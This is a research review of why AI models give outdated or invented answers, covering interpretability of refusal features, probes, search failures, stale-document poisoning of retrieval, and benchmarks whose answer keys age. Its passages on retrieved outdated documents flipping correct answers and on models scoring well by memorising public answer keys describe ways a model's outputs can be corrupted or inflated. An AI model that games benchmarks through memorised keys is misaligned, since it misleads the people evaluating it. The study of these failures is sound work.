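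*Innovation* (2026) examines the assumptions behind the 2024 version. One form of that result has an error term that grows with the size of the training corpus, so it guarantees nothing when the corpus is large enough. Kalai and Vempala removed this problem by adding an assumption about the probabilities of facts. In the 2025 theorem, the corresponding term shrinks as the data grows, but the theorem assumes that answers are random and unrelated. This is nearly true of birthdays but not of a company's successive quarterly revenues. *Innovation* also separates the claim that a calibrated model must make some errors from the claim that it makes them at a particular rate. The second claim is harder to apply to real data, though Kalai and colleagues cite experiments by Miao and Kearns (2025) that largely support the link between singletons, calibration and errors.

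The singleton explanation doesn't easily account for invented references to books and articles. Authors, publishers and other writers list the same work in many places, so few references should appear only once in the training data, yet models have often invented them. Kalai and colleagues reply that their bound is only a minimum error rate, and that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. That is a fair defence of the theorem, but it means that a model might invent a figure even for a widely reported fact, such as the score of a match that hundreds of pages covered.

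Web search raises a further doubt, because it can find a fact that the model never learned. Kalai and colleagues say that their analysis covers models with search, and the general bound does hold if the retrieved page counts as part of the question. But if the page gives the revenue, the answer is no longer arbitrary. The model can check a figure against the page, so *m* can be close to zero, and the minimum number of errors under the bound is then small or zero. They reply to the objection directly with an argument from the other half of the paper, that a benchmark with no credit for "I don't know" still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing conclusive. The pretraining argument therefore applies mainly when a chatbot finds nothing and falls back on stored knowledge, and explains little once it has found the right page.

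### A default refusal in Claude

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for the mechanism that makes a chatbot decline to answer. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released in October 2024 by their employer, Anthropic. They approximated parts of the model with a second network built from 30 million features, units that each respond to something a person can often label, such as a sport or a famous name. They traced which features affected the answer, then checked the result by strengthening or weakening those features in the original model.

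The model was given an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin. When it had to continue the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without chat formatting, it wrote "Pickleball". A pretrained model would be expected to guess like this, since the next word had to be a sport. When a user's question asked which sport Batkin plays, the model apologised and said it could find no definitive record of such a person.

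In the second case, Lindsey and colleagues found a group of "can't answer" features that push the model towards declining. The chat format activates these features, so they seem to be on by default, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. For Michael Jordan, features that respond to known people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

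When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they weakened those features for Jordan, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

The mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact isn't. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one he did not write. The "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the model had learned a good deal about Karpathy, and they suppressed the refusal. When Lindsey and colleagues weakened these features enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined, without intervention, when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and a co-author of the study.

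A question about a famous company's revenue last quarter has the same structure, with a familiar name and a figure the model may never have seen. If the mechanism works as Lindsey and colleagues describe, the company's fame would make the model more likely to invent a figure than to refuse, though they did not test this.

The account is also incomplete. Strengthening the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline to name Jordan's sport, and the other interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues say their tracing method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their published cases from those successes.

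### When answering is the default

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, found nearly the opposite arrangement in Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba. Kazei asked it 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. Kazei had dropped sports after the model answered none of 26 trial questions correctly. In a separate run, the same model graded each reply as correct, wrong or a refusal.

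| Questions | Number | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known facts from before the cutoff | 143 | 89 | 0 | 54 |
| Obscure facts from before the cutoff | 153 | 51 | 0 | 102 |
| Facts from after the cutoff | 488 | 95 | 147 | 246 |

The model never declined a question about the period before its cutoff, although it got 156 of those 296 questions wrong. Nearly all the questions about the period after the cutoff name a year, and the refusals typically begin with "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". Kazei concludes that the date triggers the refusals, rather than uncertainty about the particular fact. This model might therefore be more likely to invent an answer about an old lower-league match than about next month's fixture.

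The wrong answers were hard to identify from their wording or their probabilities. The model gave the tokens of its correct answers an average probability of about 0.90, against 0.86 for the others, and the two groups overlapped heavily.

Kazei then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict whether the model was about to decline or give a wrong answer. The probe used the model's hidden state, the list of numbers it has computed just before it writes the first word. Since the year in a question gives a strong hint, Kazei compared the probe with classifiers that used only features of the question, such as its words, length and subject. The probe was 7.4 percentage points more accurate than the best of them. For Google's Gemma 2 2B the gain was 16.3 points. For Meta's Llama 3.2 3B it was only 2.2 points, which is within the noise, though two other sets of questions gave gains of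 18 and 25 points.

Kazei also used the probe's direction to push Qwen's hidden state towards refusal. In a sample of 30 questions that Qwen had answered wrongly, this made 97% of the replies open like a refusal, but only 30% actually refused. The others gave an answer after an opening such as "As of 2024". Forcing the model to begin with those words, without changing the hidden state, produced about the same share of refusals.

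Pushing the other way on 30 questions that the model had declined turned 77% of the replies into wrong answers, so the model had not been declining questions it could answer correctly. Replies that were already correct mostly stayed correct under the same push. Kazei infers that this direction controls how a reply opens and has little effect on what the model can recall.

Kazei searched 32,768 features of Qwen for one that marks an invented answer and found none, although several features mark refusals. This suggests that the model invents an answer through the same process it uses to answer any question, but without the fact. The search covered one set of features at one layer, so a marker could exist elsewhere.

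Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to decline by default unless it recognizes a name, while Qwen3-1.7B answers by default unless the question involves a recent date. Llama 3.2 3B is closer to Claude. It declined 97.5% of the questions about later events that it did not answer correctly. Kazei suspects that training after pretraining causes the difference. Meta describes a stage in Llama 3's training that produced refusals for questions the model had answered confidently and wrongly, and the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar.

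All of Kazei's models have 4 billion weights or fewer, so large chatbots may behave differently. An automated check also flagged 22 questions for wrong reference answers or false premises, and 107 of the 488 "later" questions have answers from before the stated cutoff. A wrong reference answer could make a correct reply count as wrong in the table, but it couldn't change the number of refusals.

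## Why does web search not remove the errors?

Web search corrects many wrong answers, but many errors remain. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on questions about fast-changing facts, with and without web search. With search, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 48.6% to 70.1% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 26.4% to 49.3%, while Gemma 4 31B gained only two percentage points. Many of the questions come from a set whose writers kept revising them until leading models failed, so these figures don't measure how often an ordinary user gets a wrong answer.

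Suppose a user discussing Harlow, an imaginary company listed in London, asks an assistant on Saturday 5 December 2026, "What did the share close at?" Harlow closed at 212p on Thursday and 205p on Friday, so the correct answer is 205p. To give it, the assistant has to run a search, word the query well, get a page with Friday's price, match the price to its date, and rely on that page over older pages and its stored knowledge. Then it has to report the price and the date correctly.

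### Deciding whether to search

Whether a search runs usually depends on the model, and models differ widely in how often they search. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), GPT searched for 140 of 1,000 user prompts and Claude searched for 825 of the same 1,000. Many prompts need no search, so neither number is an error rate. But one assistant may look up a current price while another answers from its training data.

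Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, tested when models choose to search, using 200 multiple-choice questions about news from 17 and 18 November 2025, which to their knowledge was after the models' training cutoffs. One question was which precious metal had fallen by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for 90% to 92% of the questions and got 83% right. Mistral Small searched for only 39 of 191 but got 38 of those 39 right. For the other 152, it chose "not enough information" 90 times and otherwise relied on stored knowledge. The comparison is uneven because Mistral Small and Grok were told to search only for current information or obscure facts, while GPT-5 mini did not receive that instruction because of a coding error.

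The wording of a question can also affect whether a model searches. Pathirage and Srijomkwan score models from −1 to 1, roughly by adding a point when a model searches and answers correctly and subtracting one when it fails to search. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast scored 0.83 to 0.85 on questions that contained a year or a word such as "recent" or "today", and 0.57 to 0.58 on the rest. The question "What did the share close at?" contains neither, so adding a date might make an assistant more likely to search.

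A model would not need that hint if it could judge how soon an answer goes out of date. *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) introduces RecencyQA, a dataset for testing this. Each of its 4,031 questions has a label for how soon the answer is likely to change, in twelve classes from "within an hour" to "never". A second label records whether that class depends on context, as it does for 1,121 questions. For example, the leader of the Olympic medal table can change within hours during the Games but not between them. Similarly, a share price moves while the exchange is open but not at weekends.

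The best of six open models, Gemma 3 27B, chose the right class for 52% of the questions when its prompt included a few worked examples, and came within one class for 79%. Accuracy was 42% on questions whose class depends on context and 56% on the others. When Piryani and colleagues added a short description of the situation, accuracy on the context-dependent questions rose to 49%, while accuracy on the others barely changed.

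Gemma also answered each question in two situations that called for different classes. It was right about 45% to 47% of the time in each situation, but right in both for only 15% of the questions. If its successes in the two situations were unrelated, the figure would be about 21%, so the model seems inclined to repeat its first judgement. The labels, which Llama 3.3 70B produced, are also imperfect. In a sample of 240 questions, the majority view of human annotators matched 76% of the recency labels.

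RecencyQA tests whether models can judge how soon an answer will change, not whether they decide to search, and many of the mistakes would be harmless in an assistant. A model that expects a closing price to change "within a few days" instead of "within a day" still has good reason to look it up. Treating the name of a football team's coach as settled would be a more serious mistake, because a coach may stay for years or leave after a month.

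### Finding Friday's price

A search can return the wrong information because the query is wrong. Hu and colleagues give a wrong time expression as an example. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that some models guess the current year from their training, so an assistant might search for "Harlow closing price December 2025" and find a genuine closing price that is a year old.

Even with a good query, old pages can rank above new ones. A long article about a takeover bid for Harlow in 2024 may match the words "Harlow share price" better than a two-line market report from Friday. Many systems therefore use a re-ranker, a program that reorders the search results before the model reads them. *FRESCO* (2026) tests re-rankers with facts and their dates from Wikidata, and matching passages from old and new versions of Wikipedia articles. Some passages answer the question with an outdated fact, while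 others are current but don't contain the answer, so a re-ranker fails if it sorts only by relevance or only by date.

The search tool also affects the results. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 did much worse with third-party tools than with its built-in search.

A page's date may differ from the date of the price on it. A share-price page that updates itself could carry Saturday's date and show 205p as the last price and 212p as the "previous close". Pages can also repeat old claims under new dates, and Hu and colleagues included such pages in a controlled benchmark. One misleading page, dated 2026, lists Tom Coyne and Serban Ghenea as tied with four Album of the Year wins each, as they were before February 2024.

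Other misleading pages in that benchmark are new and accurate but answer a slightly different question, such as which artist has won the award most often. If Harlow's shares also traded in New York, a report of the closing price there could mislead a model in the same way. In two earlier benchmarks that Hu and colleagues examined, almost all the misleading pages were older than the correct one, so a model could do well by always choosing the newest page.

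To find where assistants fail, Hu and colleagues first checked whether the search results contained the information needed. They then reran the model with only the pages that support the correct answer. If it still failed, they attributed the error to its reading of those pages. If it succeeded, they added the other search results and ran it again, and they attributed any failure in this run to distraction by those results. Distraction by conflicting pages was the main problem for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two strongest models tested. An assistant can therefore still answer 212p when its input includes Friday's market report.

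### When an old page replaces a correct answer

A search can also make a correct answer wrong. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, studied cases in which a model answers correctly without retrieval and then incorrectly when its input includes an outdated document. Nobody has forged the document, which was correct when it was written. The poisoning rate is

*P* = (correct answers that become wrong with the outdated document) / (answers that were correct without it).

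One dataset contains 317 reversals, questions whose accepted answer has changed, with 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. In 2024, for example, the US Supreme Court ended the rule that courts should defer to federal agencies' reading of unclear laws. Each question comes with one document that supports the old answer and one that supports the new.

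The neutral prompt included the document and its year without instructions for using it. The other prompt instructed the model to follow the document if it conflicted with the model's prior knowledge. The table gives the poisoning rates for two small models.

| Domain | Qwen2.5-7B, neutral | Qwen2.5-7B, told to follow | Llama-3.1-8B, neutral | Llama-3.1-8B, told to follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 37% | 75% | 30% | 66% |
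| Law | 44% | 62% | 17% | 20% |
| Software | 29% | 35% | 16% | 29% |
| Platform policy | 41% | 54% | 15% | 42% |

The study's headline figures come only from its medical questions, 53 for Llama and 51 for Qwen. Under neutral instructions, Llama answered 30% of them wrong and Qwen 37%. With the instruction to follow the document, those rates rose to 66% and 75%. In each model, the instruction made 19 more answers wrong and corrected none. In the other three domains, the prompt with this instruction also called the document "most current", but in medicine, adding that label to the instruction made no detectable difference.

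Larger models were not consistently safer. When told to follow the document, Llama 3.1 70B changed 91% of its correct medical answers but only 17% of its correct software answers. Without retrieval, GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions in every domain correctly. When given one outdated document, it changed 74 of its 83 correct answers in medicine and 12 of 46 in law.

The models used current documents well. On the medical questions, Ahmed and colleagues gave six Qwen and Llama models the up-to-date document with the same instruction to follow it. The models followed it in 97% to 100% of the cases they had got wrong on their own, and none of their correct answers became wrong. Developers therefore have a reason to tell a model to trust retrieved pages, because the instruction helps when a page is current, but it does the most harm when the page is out of date.

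None of the four domains is finance or sports, and the results carry over only in part. Poisoning can happen only when the model already has a correct answer, and no model can recall Friday's closing price from its training. An outdated page therefore supplies a stale price where the model had none. A closer parallel is a coach appointed shortly before the training cutoff. The model can recall the new coach's name, but most of the pages that a search returns still list the predecessor.

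Conversely, a model may keep an outdated answer even when its input includes a current page. For example, it may repeat a former coach's name from its stored knowledge although the page names the new one.

### The same document on two dates

The current and outdated documents in the poisoning test differ in content, so the test can't isolate how models use dates. Ahmed and colleagues therefore took 50 reversals for which official sources show when the old advice stopped applying. For each reversal, they showed each model the old document twice, once with the question dated before the advice stopped applying and once with it dated after. The document, question, answer options and instructions were otherwise identical.

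A model that used the dates properly would give the old answer the first time and the new one the second. Ahmed and colleagues measured this with the gap

*G* = (share of old answers while the document is valid) − (share of old answers after it has expired).

A perfect model would have a gap of 1. Qwen2.5-72B had a gap of 0.12 and Llama-3.1-70B had a gap of 0.14, equivalent to switching answers on 6 and 7 of the 50 questions. When the prompt also gave the date the old advice stopped applying, Qwen switched on all 50. Llama switched on 47 when the date was in a sentence and on all 50 when it was in a small table. The 7B and 8B models improved much less, to gaps between 0.18 and 0.42.

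The larger models can evidently compare two dates when the prompt gives them both, but a document normally carries only its publication date. A market report from Thursday that gives Harlow's price as 212p doesn't mention that the figure will stop being the latest close on Friday afternoon. Software could work out that time from the exchange's calendar and put it next to the price, so prices may be easier to handle than medical advice. The same method wouldn't work for a coach's name, because nobody can give the end date in advance.

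Asking the model whether a document is out of date is an unreliable safeguard. Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded, but it also gave that label to 39 of the 87 current ones. When a separate prompt told it to follow the outdated document, it failed on 35 of the 53 questions it could answer correctly without one.

### Ranking newer pages higher

Ahmed and colleagues also tried to keep outdated documents away from the model. Their re-ranker scores each document as

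score = 0.5 × relevance + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 × replacement.

Relevance measures how similar the document's text is to the question. Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the collection to 1 for the newest. Replacement is 1 if the document contains explicit wording about one rule replacing another, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the collection runs from 2022 to 2026 and no document has such wording. A 2026 document with a relevance of 0.7 then scores 0.85, while a 2022 document with a relevance of 0.9 scores 0.45.

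One study tested a re-ranker that uses document dates with Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o, on law and medicine questions that each came with one current and two outdated documents. When the dates were accurate, poisoning by outdated documents fell by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points compared with ranking by relevance alone, but remained at 53% to 61%. Without dates, poisoning fell by 1 to 4 points in three of the four comparisons and rose slightly in the fourth, and none of the changes was statistically significant. When the dates were wrong, the re-ranker never selected the current document in any of four domains.

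This re-ranker would be too coarse for Harlow, because its recency term uses only the year. Thursday's and Friday's reports are both from 2026, so the one whose wording is closer to the question would rank higher. A version for share prices would need to use the day, and a version for live prices would need to use the minute.

### Forecasts that read like results

Some old pages still describe a past event as upcoming. For example, *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a catalogue of errors from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, reports that in June 2025 Microsoft's Copilot said two NASA astronauts were "expected to return to Earth in February", although they had already returned. The catalogue also lists the opposite error, in which an assistant treats a future event as past, but it doesn't explain how that happens.

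The cause of the false scores for unplayed matches is also unknown. Previews are one possible source, though this is conjecture. A preview of a football match may contain a predicted score, the likely scorers and the result of the teams' last meeting, so it can resemble a match report. Search tools often pass on an extract instead of the whole page, and if the extract leaves out a heading that says "Prediction", the model could mistake the predicted score for a result.

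Financial pages can cause the same confusion. Articles written before a company publishes its results report the revenue that analysts expect, and they stay online afterwards. An assistant that finds one might give the expected figure as the actual one. It might also give an analyst's target of 240p for Harlow as the current share price. No study cited here measures how often either mistake happens.

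Search may even make a model less likely to decline a question about the score of an unplayed match. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that search makes models more accurate on questions that have an answer but worse at declining those that don't. Models declined much more often when the retrieved pages included evidence that there was no answer. A page that says "kick-off delayed" might therefore prevent an invented score, while a page of predictions could encourage one.

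### What journalists found in assistants' news answers

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a joint study by the EBU and the BBC, covers 2,709 answers that 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries collected from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in late May and early June 2025. The broadcasters' journalists rated the answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them and a significant accuracy problem in 20%.

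The EBU calls outdated information one of the most common accuracy problems but doesn't give a separate figure for it. According to its press release (EBU, 2025), the 20% includes both hallucinated details and outdated information, so we can't tell from the study how many errors were stale and how many were invented.

Many of the published examples are about office-holders. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope several weeks after his death. ChatGPT also called Olaf Scholz Germany's chancellor and Jens Stoltenberg NATO's secretary general. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the German broadcaster's account of its part in the study, notes that Friedrich Merz had replaced Scholz a month earlier. When asked who had won Portugal's parliamentary election, Copilot gave the 2024 result, although the country had voted again in May 2025.

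The examples show failures at different steps. Copilot used old pages in two of them. It cited a 2006 BBC article when it said that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, and it relied on a 2023 article when it said that NATO had 30 members instead of 32. In the case of the pope, however, the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* says that a source ChatGPT cited had the correct information. ChatGPT may have relied on its stored knowledge instead, but the study could not look inside the model to check.

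Numbers that had recently changed were also difficult. Of the answers to "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?", 47% had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9% of the answers about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup. News sites published many successive death tolls after the earthquake, and the older reports stayed online, just as Thursday's closing price stays online after Friday's is published.

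Across all 3,113 questions, including those that individual broadcasters added, the assistants declined to answer only 17, or 0.5%. The EBU compares this with a finding by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, that chatbots' non-response rate fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero in August 2025 as the chatbots adopted web search.

The study is a limited guide to current assistants. Its prompts asked for the broadcaster's own material where possible, which may have led the assistants to an old page when a newer one existed elsewhere. The systems tested are also more than a year old. In the BBC's own ratings, the share of answers with significant accuracy problems had already fallen from 31% in December 2024 to 25% in mid-2025, although the product versions and some methods differed.

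Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (July 2026) still quoted the October 2025 figures, which suggests that the EBU had no newer ones to cite. It also reports that 10% of respondents to a Reuters Institute survey now use chatbots for news.

An assistant can find the right information and still make a mistake when writing the answer. One of the Copilot replies named Francis as the current pope and then gave the date of his death. In the Harlow example, an assistant could read Friday's report correctly and still write "212p at Friday's close", combining the price from one page with the date from another. An answer that gives the price, the date and a link to the page lets the user catch such a mistake, provided that the link supports the claim. In the EBU study, 31% of answers had significant sourcing problems, including claims that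 the cited page did not support.

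## How can a test keep up with prices and other answers that change?

Researchers count stale and invented answers by comparing them with an answer key, but the key goes out of date too. SelfAware, a set of test questions released in 2023, asks for the world's most populated country and gives China as the reference answer. The correct answer is now India, so a grader who follows the key marks "India" wrong and "China" right.

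### How an answer key ages

Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, measured this problem in five benchmarks that researchers still use, including SelfAware. They used a language model to pick out about 1,900 time-sensitive questions, then searched the web for the current answers on 18 and 19 July 2025. They also put the questions to eight models released between July 2023 and September 2024.

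For each question, write *y* for the reference answer, *y*\* for the current answer and *ŷ* for the model's answer. The study's three measures are shares of the time-sensitive questions:

- drift score = share with *y* ≠ *y*\*
- misleading rate = share with *ŷ* = *y*\* and *ŷ* ≠ *y*
- alignment gap = (share with *ŷ* = *y*\*) − (share with *ŷ* = *y*)

The drift score depends only on the benchmark and the date. The misleading rate counts the questions on which a model gives the current answer and is marked wrong. The alignment gap is the model's accuracy on current facts minus its accuracy on the benchmark's answer key.

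Suppose a benchmark has 100 time-sensitive questions, and 30 of its reference answers are out of date. On those 30, a model gives the current answer 15 times, the old answer 10 times and something else 5 times. On the other 70, it is right 40 times. The drift score is 30% and the misleading rate is 15%. The model gives the current answer on 55 questions (15 + 40) and matches the reference answer on 50 (10 + 40), so the gap is +5 points. Correct answers marked wrong offset outdated answers marked right, so the gap can be near zero even when there are many of both.

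| Benchmark | Released | Time-sensitive questions | Published drift score | Misleading rate, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 2% of the benchmark | 37% | 9–20% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 14% | 64% | 8–17% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 10% | 24% | 10–24% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 20% | 37% | 8–23% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 11% | 28% | 11–22% |

Two of the published drift scores conflict with the paper's other results. GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer to 77.8% of BoolQ's time-sensitive questions. For 17.1% of the questions, that current answer was marked wrong because it differed from the answer key. For the other 60.7%, it matched the key, so those reference answers cannot be out of date. BoolQ's drift score can therefore be at most about 39%, but the published figure is 63.78%. The same kind of arithmetic gives Natural Questions a drift score of at least 35%, but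 the published figure is 24.19%. Each published figure is identical to Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on current facts in the same benchmark, so a copying error seems likely. The other three scores fit the rest of the data to within about a percentage point.

Jiang and colleagues observe that the older BoolQ has drifted most and the newer SelfAware less. Once BoolQ's figure is corrected, drift shows little relation to age across the five benchmarks. SelfAware also takes questions from older datasets, so some of its answers are older than its release date suggests.

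The searches also introduce some errors. People checked 105 of the retrieved answers and judged 89.5% of them accurate, so perhaps one in ten of the "current" answers is wrong. Most of those wrong answers would count as drift.

An outdated answer key penalizes the most up-to-date models most. GPT-4o-mini's answers matched current facts more often than those of the other seven models on every benchmark, yet it had the highest misleading rate on four of the five. An outdated key can also reverse a ranking. On BoolQ's time-sensitive questions, Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the key 70% of the time and Ministral 8B 55%, but Ministral matched current facts slightly more often, by 60% to 58%.

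The same answer key also marks stale answers correct. On Natural Questions, GPT-4o-mini gave a current answer that was marked wrong on 24% of the time-sensitive questions and an outdated answer that was marked correct on about 11% (calculated by subtraction). A developer who used these questions to find stale answers would miss some of them and count some current answers as errors.

Outdated answers have a much smaller effect on a benchmark's overall score, because most questions have lasting answers. GPT-4o-mini's gap on the time-sensitive questions in Natural Questions was 13 points, but those are only a tenth of the questions, so correcting the answer key would raise its overall score by about 1.3 points. On TriviaQA, the correction would add about 0.2 points. An old benchmark can therefore still be a reasonable test of general knowledge even if it no longer measures current knowledge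 well.

BoolQ also supplies a passage with each question, and the passages are as old as the answers. GPT-4o-mini's gap was +4.4 points without the passages and −14.9 with them. Answering from the passage is correct on a reading test, but a developer who used the score to measure factual knowledge would be rewarding the model for relying on old passages.

### What to renew

A test can keep the same questions and have people revise the answers. FreshQA, a benchmark from 2023 and 2024, works this way, and its makers search the web for the latest answers. If the imaginary club that Costa coaches hired someone else, an editor would replace Costa's name in the answer key. This work never ends, and the key can go out of date between revisions. Weekly revisions would suit a list of coaches but would leave closing prices wrong on most days.

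RealTime QA, from 2022 and 2023, instead published a new set of questions about recent news each week. Several later projects have automated that idea. *LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) builds a regularly updated test of web search from fresh news. LiveSearchBench, from 2025, compares two successive copies of the Wikidata database and generates questions, at three levels of difficulty, about the facts that changed. A database query then checks that each question has only one answer. If the club replaced Costa, the next comparison might produce a new question about the successor.

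Questions written new each month are hard to answer from stored knowledge, but they also make a model's scores hard to compare over time. If the score falls, the model may have become worse at finding current facts, or the new questions may be harder.

A third approach starts from a database that records when each fact became true and when it stopped being true. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (Kim, Wang and Whang, 2026) uses this approach in a benchmark called TDBench. The benchmark's software builds questions and answers with temporal SQL, a query language that can select the records valid at a given time. Given three rows for Adams, Brandt and Costa, such a query could produce the correct answer for any date since July 2018, and a grader could tell a stale answer from an invented one. Someone still has to update the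 database as facts change.

Test makers can also avoid the problem by fixing the date. *An Agent Framework for Real-Time Financial Information Searching with Large Language Models* (2025) presents 1,500 multiple-choice questions about finance between June and October 2024, each tied to a particular time. The answers don't change, but the training data of current models now covers those months. A model could answer some of the questions from that data without searching, so the test has become a weaker measure of how well a model finds new information.

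### A program in place of an answer

*LiveSearch* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the wording of each question fixed and replaces the stored answer used in other benchmarks with a short program that fetches the current value from a professional financial database. Each question also has a matching rule that determines how close a model's answer must be. A daily job reruns every program and saves the results, with no person or language model involved.

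One question asks for the latest trading day's closing price of Beijing Automotive, which trades in Hong Kong. The program requests the share's price history up to a given end date, takes the closing price from the most recent trading day, and writes it in a fixed format. The table shows the answer over three days in September 2026. The prices are made up, but in the real data, too, Monday's answer was wrong on both later days.

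| Date of the test | End date in the program | Reference answer | Result of repeating Monday's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 14 September | 14 September | HK$2.10 | Correct |
| Tuesday 15 September | 15 September | HK$2.16 | Wrong |
| Wednesday 16 September | 16 September | HK$2.03 | Wrong |

The question can stay the same because its text contains no calendar date. Software rejects any question that names one and allows only phrases such as "the most recent trading day" or "the latest disclosed reporting period". The dates appear only in the program, where the daily job can change them.

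Each run produces a dated file that nobody changes afterwards. The file records the reference answer, the unrounded value, the period it belongs to and the exact request the program sent. Each model's score refers to one of these files, so someone who checks Monday's run in December can use Monday's answers, even if the database has changed since. The program excludes prices that change from minute to minute, because two runs on the same day would otherwise produce different reference answers.

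The matching rule has three forms. The strictest rounds the model's answer to the precision of the reference answer and requires the two to be equal. The second accepts any wording with the same meaning, which suits names. The third, for approximate matches, rounds both answers to the precision of the less precise one, but to no fewer than two decimals, and accepts the model's answer if they match. It also accepts the unrounded value or a small relative error. An answer with the wrong sign fails under all three, so a model that reports a small rise when the value fell slightly is wrong, however close the numbers are.

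Wang and colleagues use a language model only to help write the questions. Their software queries the database and lists the values that a program could extract from each reply. The language model judges which values are worth asking about and writes a question for each, but it cannot choose a different value. The software then compares the program's result with the value the model identified as the one the question asks for, and drops the question if the two differ by more than 1%. It can reuse the wording for other companies by changing the name and code. This process produced 3,320 questions, from which the researchers selected 153 for the study.

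### Three days in September

On a given day, about 110 of the 153 programs return a value. The others have no value to return, for example because nobody made a large off-exchange trade in the share concerned. Wang and colleagues followed 109 questions that had an answer on each day from 14 to 16 September 2026. The reference answer changed at least once for 76 of them, or 70%. All 18 questions about US share prices and trading changed answers, as did 45 of the 54 about Hong Kong shares. Answers about official interest rates hardly changed.

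The researchers then tested what would happen if a model had learned the answer key. Once a benchmark is public, its answers can enter the training data of later models, which may then score well from memory. To imitate this, the researchers submitted one day's reference answers on a later day, as if a model had produced them. Of Monday's 109 answers, 66 failed on Tuesday and 71 failed on Wednesday. Of Tuesday's, 68 failed on Wednesday.

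So copying the previous day's answer key would still score about 39%. Some questions are about values that rarely change, such as a bank deposit rate that stayed at 1.30% throughout. A benchmark can be updated daily and still contain many questions that a memorised answer gets right, so a score for the fast-changing questions alone is a better measure of retrieval than a single overall score.

A stale answer can also become correct again. Four of Monday's answers failed on Tuesday and passed on Wednesday. For one Hong Kong share, the daily change in an adjusted price was −0.01, then 0.005, then −0.005 Hong Kong dollars. The key rounds these to −0.01, 0.01 and −0.01, so Monday's answer matched Wednesday's key although the underlying values differed. Rounding also hid a fall in another share's opening price from 0.039 to 0.038 dollars, which the key listed as 0.04 on all three days.

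Asking the same questions again shows changes in a model's performance that an average would hide. On 85 questions asked on both Monday and Wednesday, DeepSeek V4 Pro got 57 right each day, but 11 of its answers went from right to wrong and 11 from wrong to right. Answers from Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 changed in a similar way.

Some of the decline was unrelated to price changes. On the 29 of 85 questions whose reference answer was the same on both days, the three models lost six, three and five correct answers and gained none. Each model ran only once per day, so the study cannot distinguish random variation from a change in the search results. A developer who saw only the fall in the average might wrongly attribute these errors to price changes.

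### Why models with search missed a quarter of the answers

Wang and colleagues gave six models tools for searching the web and fetching pages, told them the date, and instructed them to rely on what they found. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 76.7%, Claude Opus 5 76.2%, Step 5 Preview and GPT-6 Astra 74.5% each, GLM-5.3 73.3%, and Kimi K3 70.9%. On a typical day's set of 110 questions, first and last place would be only about six questions apart, so the order means little. Most of the researchers work for StepFun, which makes Step 5 Preview.

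The scores probably understate how well models answer everyday questions about prices. The researchers dropped any type of question that five models all answered correctly in a trial run, and they spread the rest evenly across companies ranging from well-known to obscure. The models could not use the professional database that supplies the answers, and some values may not be on the open web. In a pilot with 86 questions, all 11 models solved the same 41, and no model solved any of another 10.

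When the models made errors, they had usually run several searches and compared two or three pages, but the pages did not contain exactly what the question asked for. Too little searching was rarely the cause.

In some cases the model's answer and the answer key used different definitions. Data providers adjust share prices for splits and dividends in different ways, so a model could copy an adjusted price accurately from one website and still not match the key. To find the value of a day's trading in a US share, models multiplied the number of shares sold by the closing price. If investors trade a million shares at an average of $10.40 and the closing price is $11, this method gives $11 million, but the true total is $10.4 million.

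Other errors came from how models interpreted the word "latest". Some Hong Kong shares go a whole day without a trade. The program takes the latest session to be the last day on which the share traded, but models reported the day without trades that they saw on public pages. US shares raise a similar difficulty, because the American market is still open or has yet to open when the day ends in China. For a test dated 16 September, the programs use the US session of 15 September, so a model that gave a live price from New York would be marked wrong even though its information was newer.

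Models also relied on secondary sources without checking them. Several took the yield on two-year Chinese government bonds from a website that gave 1.247%, although other models found the official figure of 1.2439%. The difference of about 0.003 percentage points would matter to a bond trader but to few other people.

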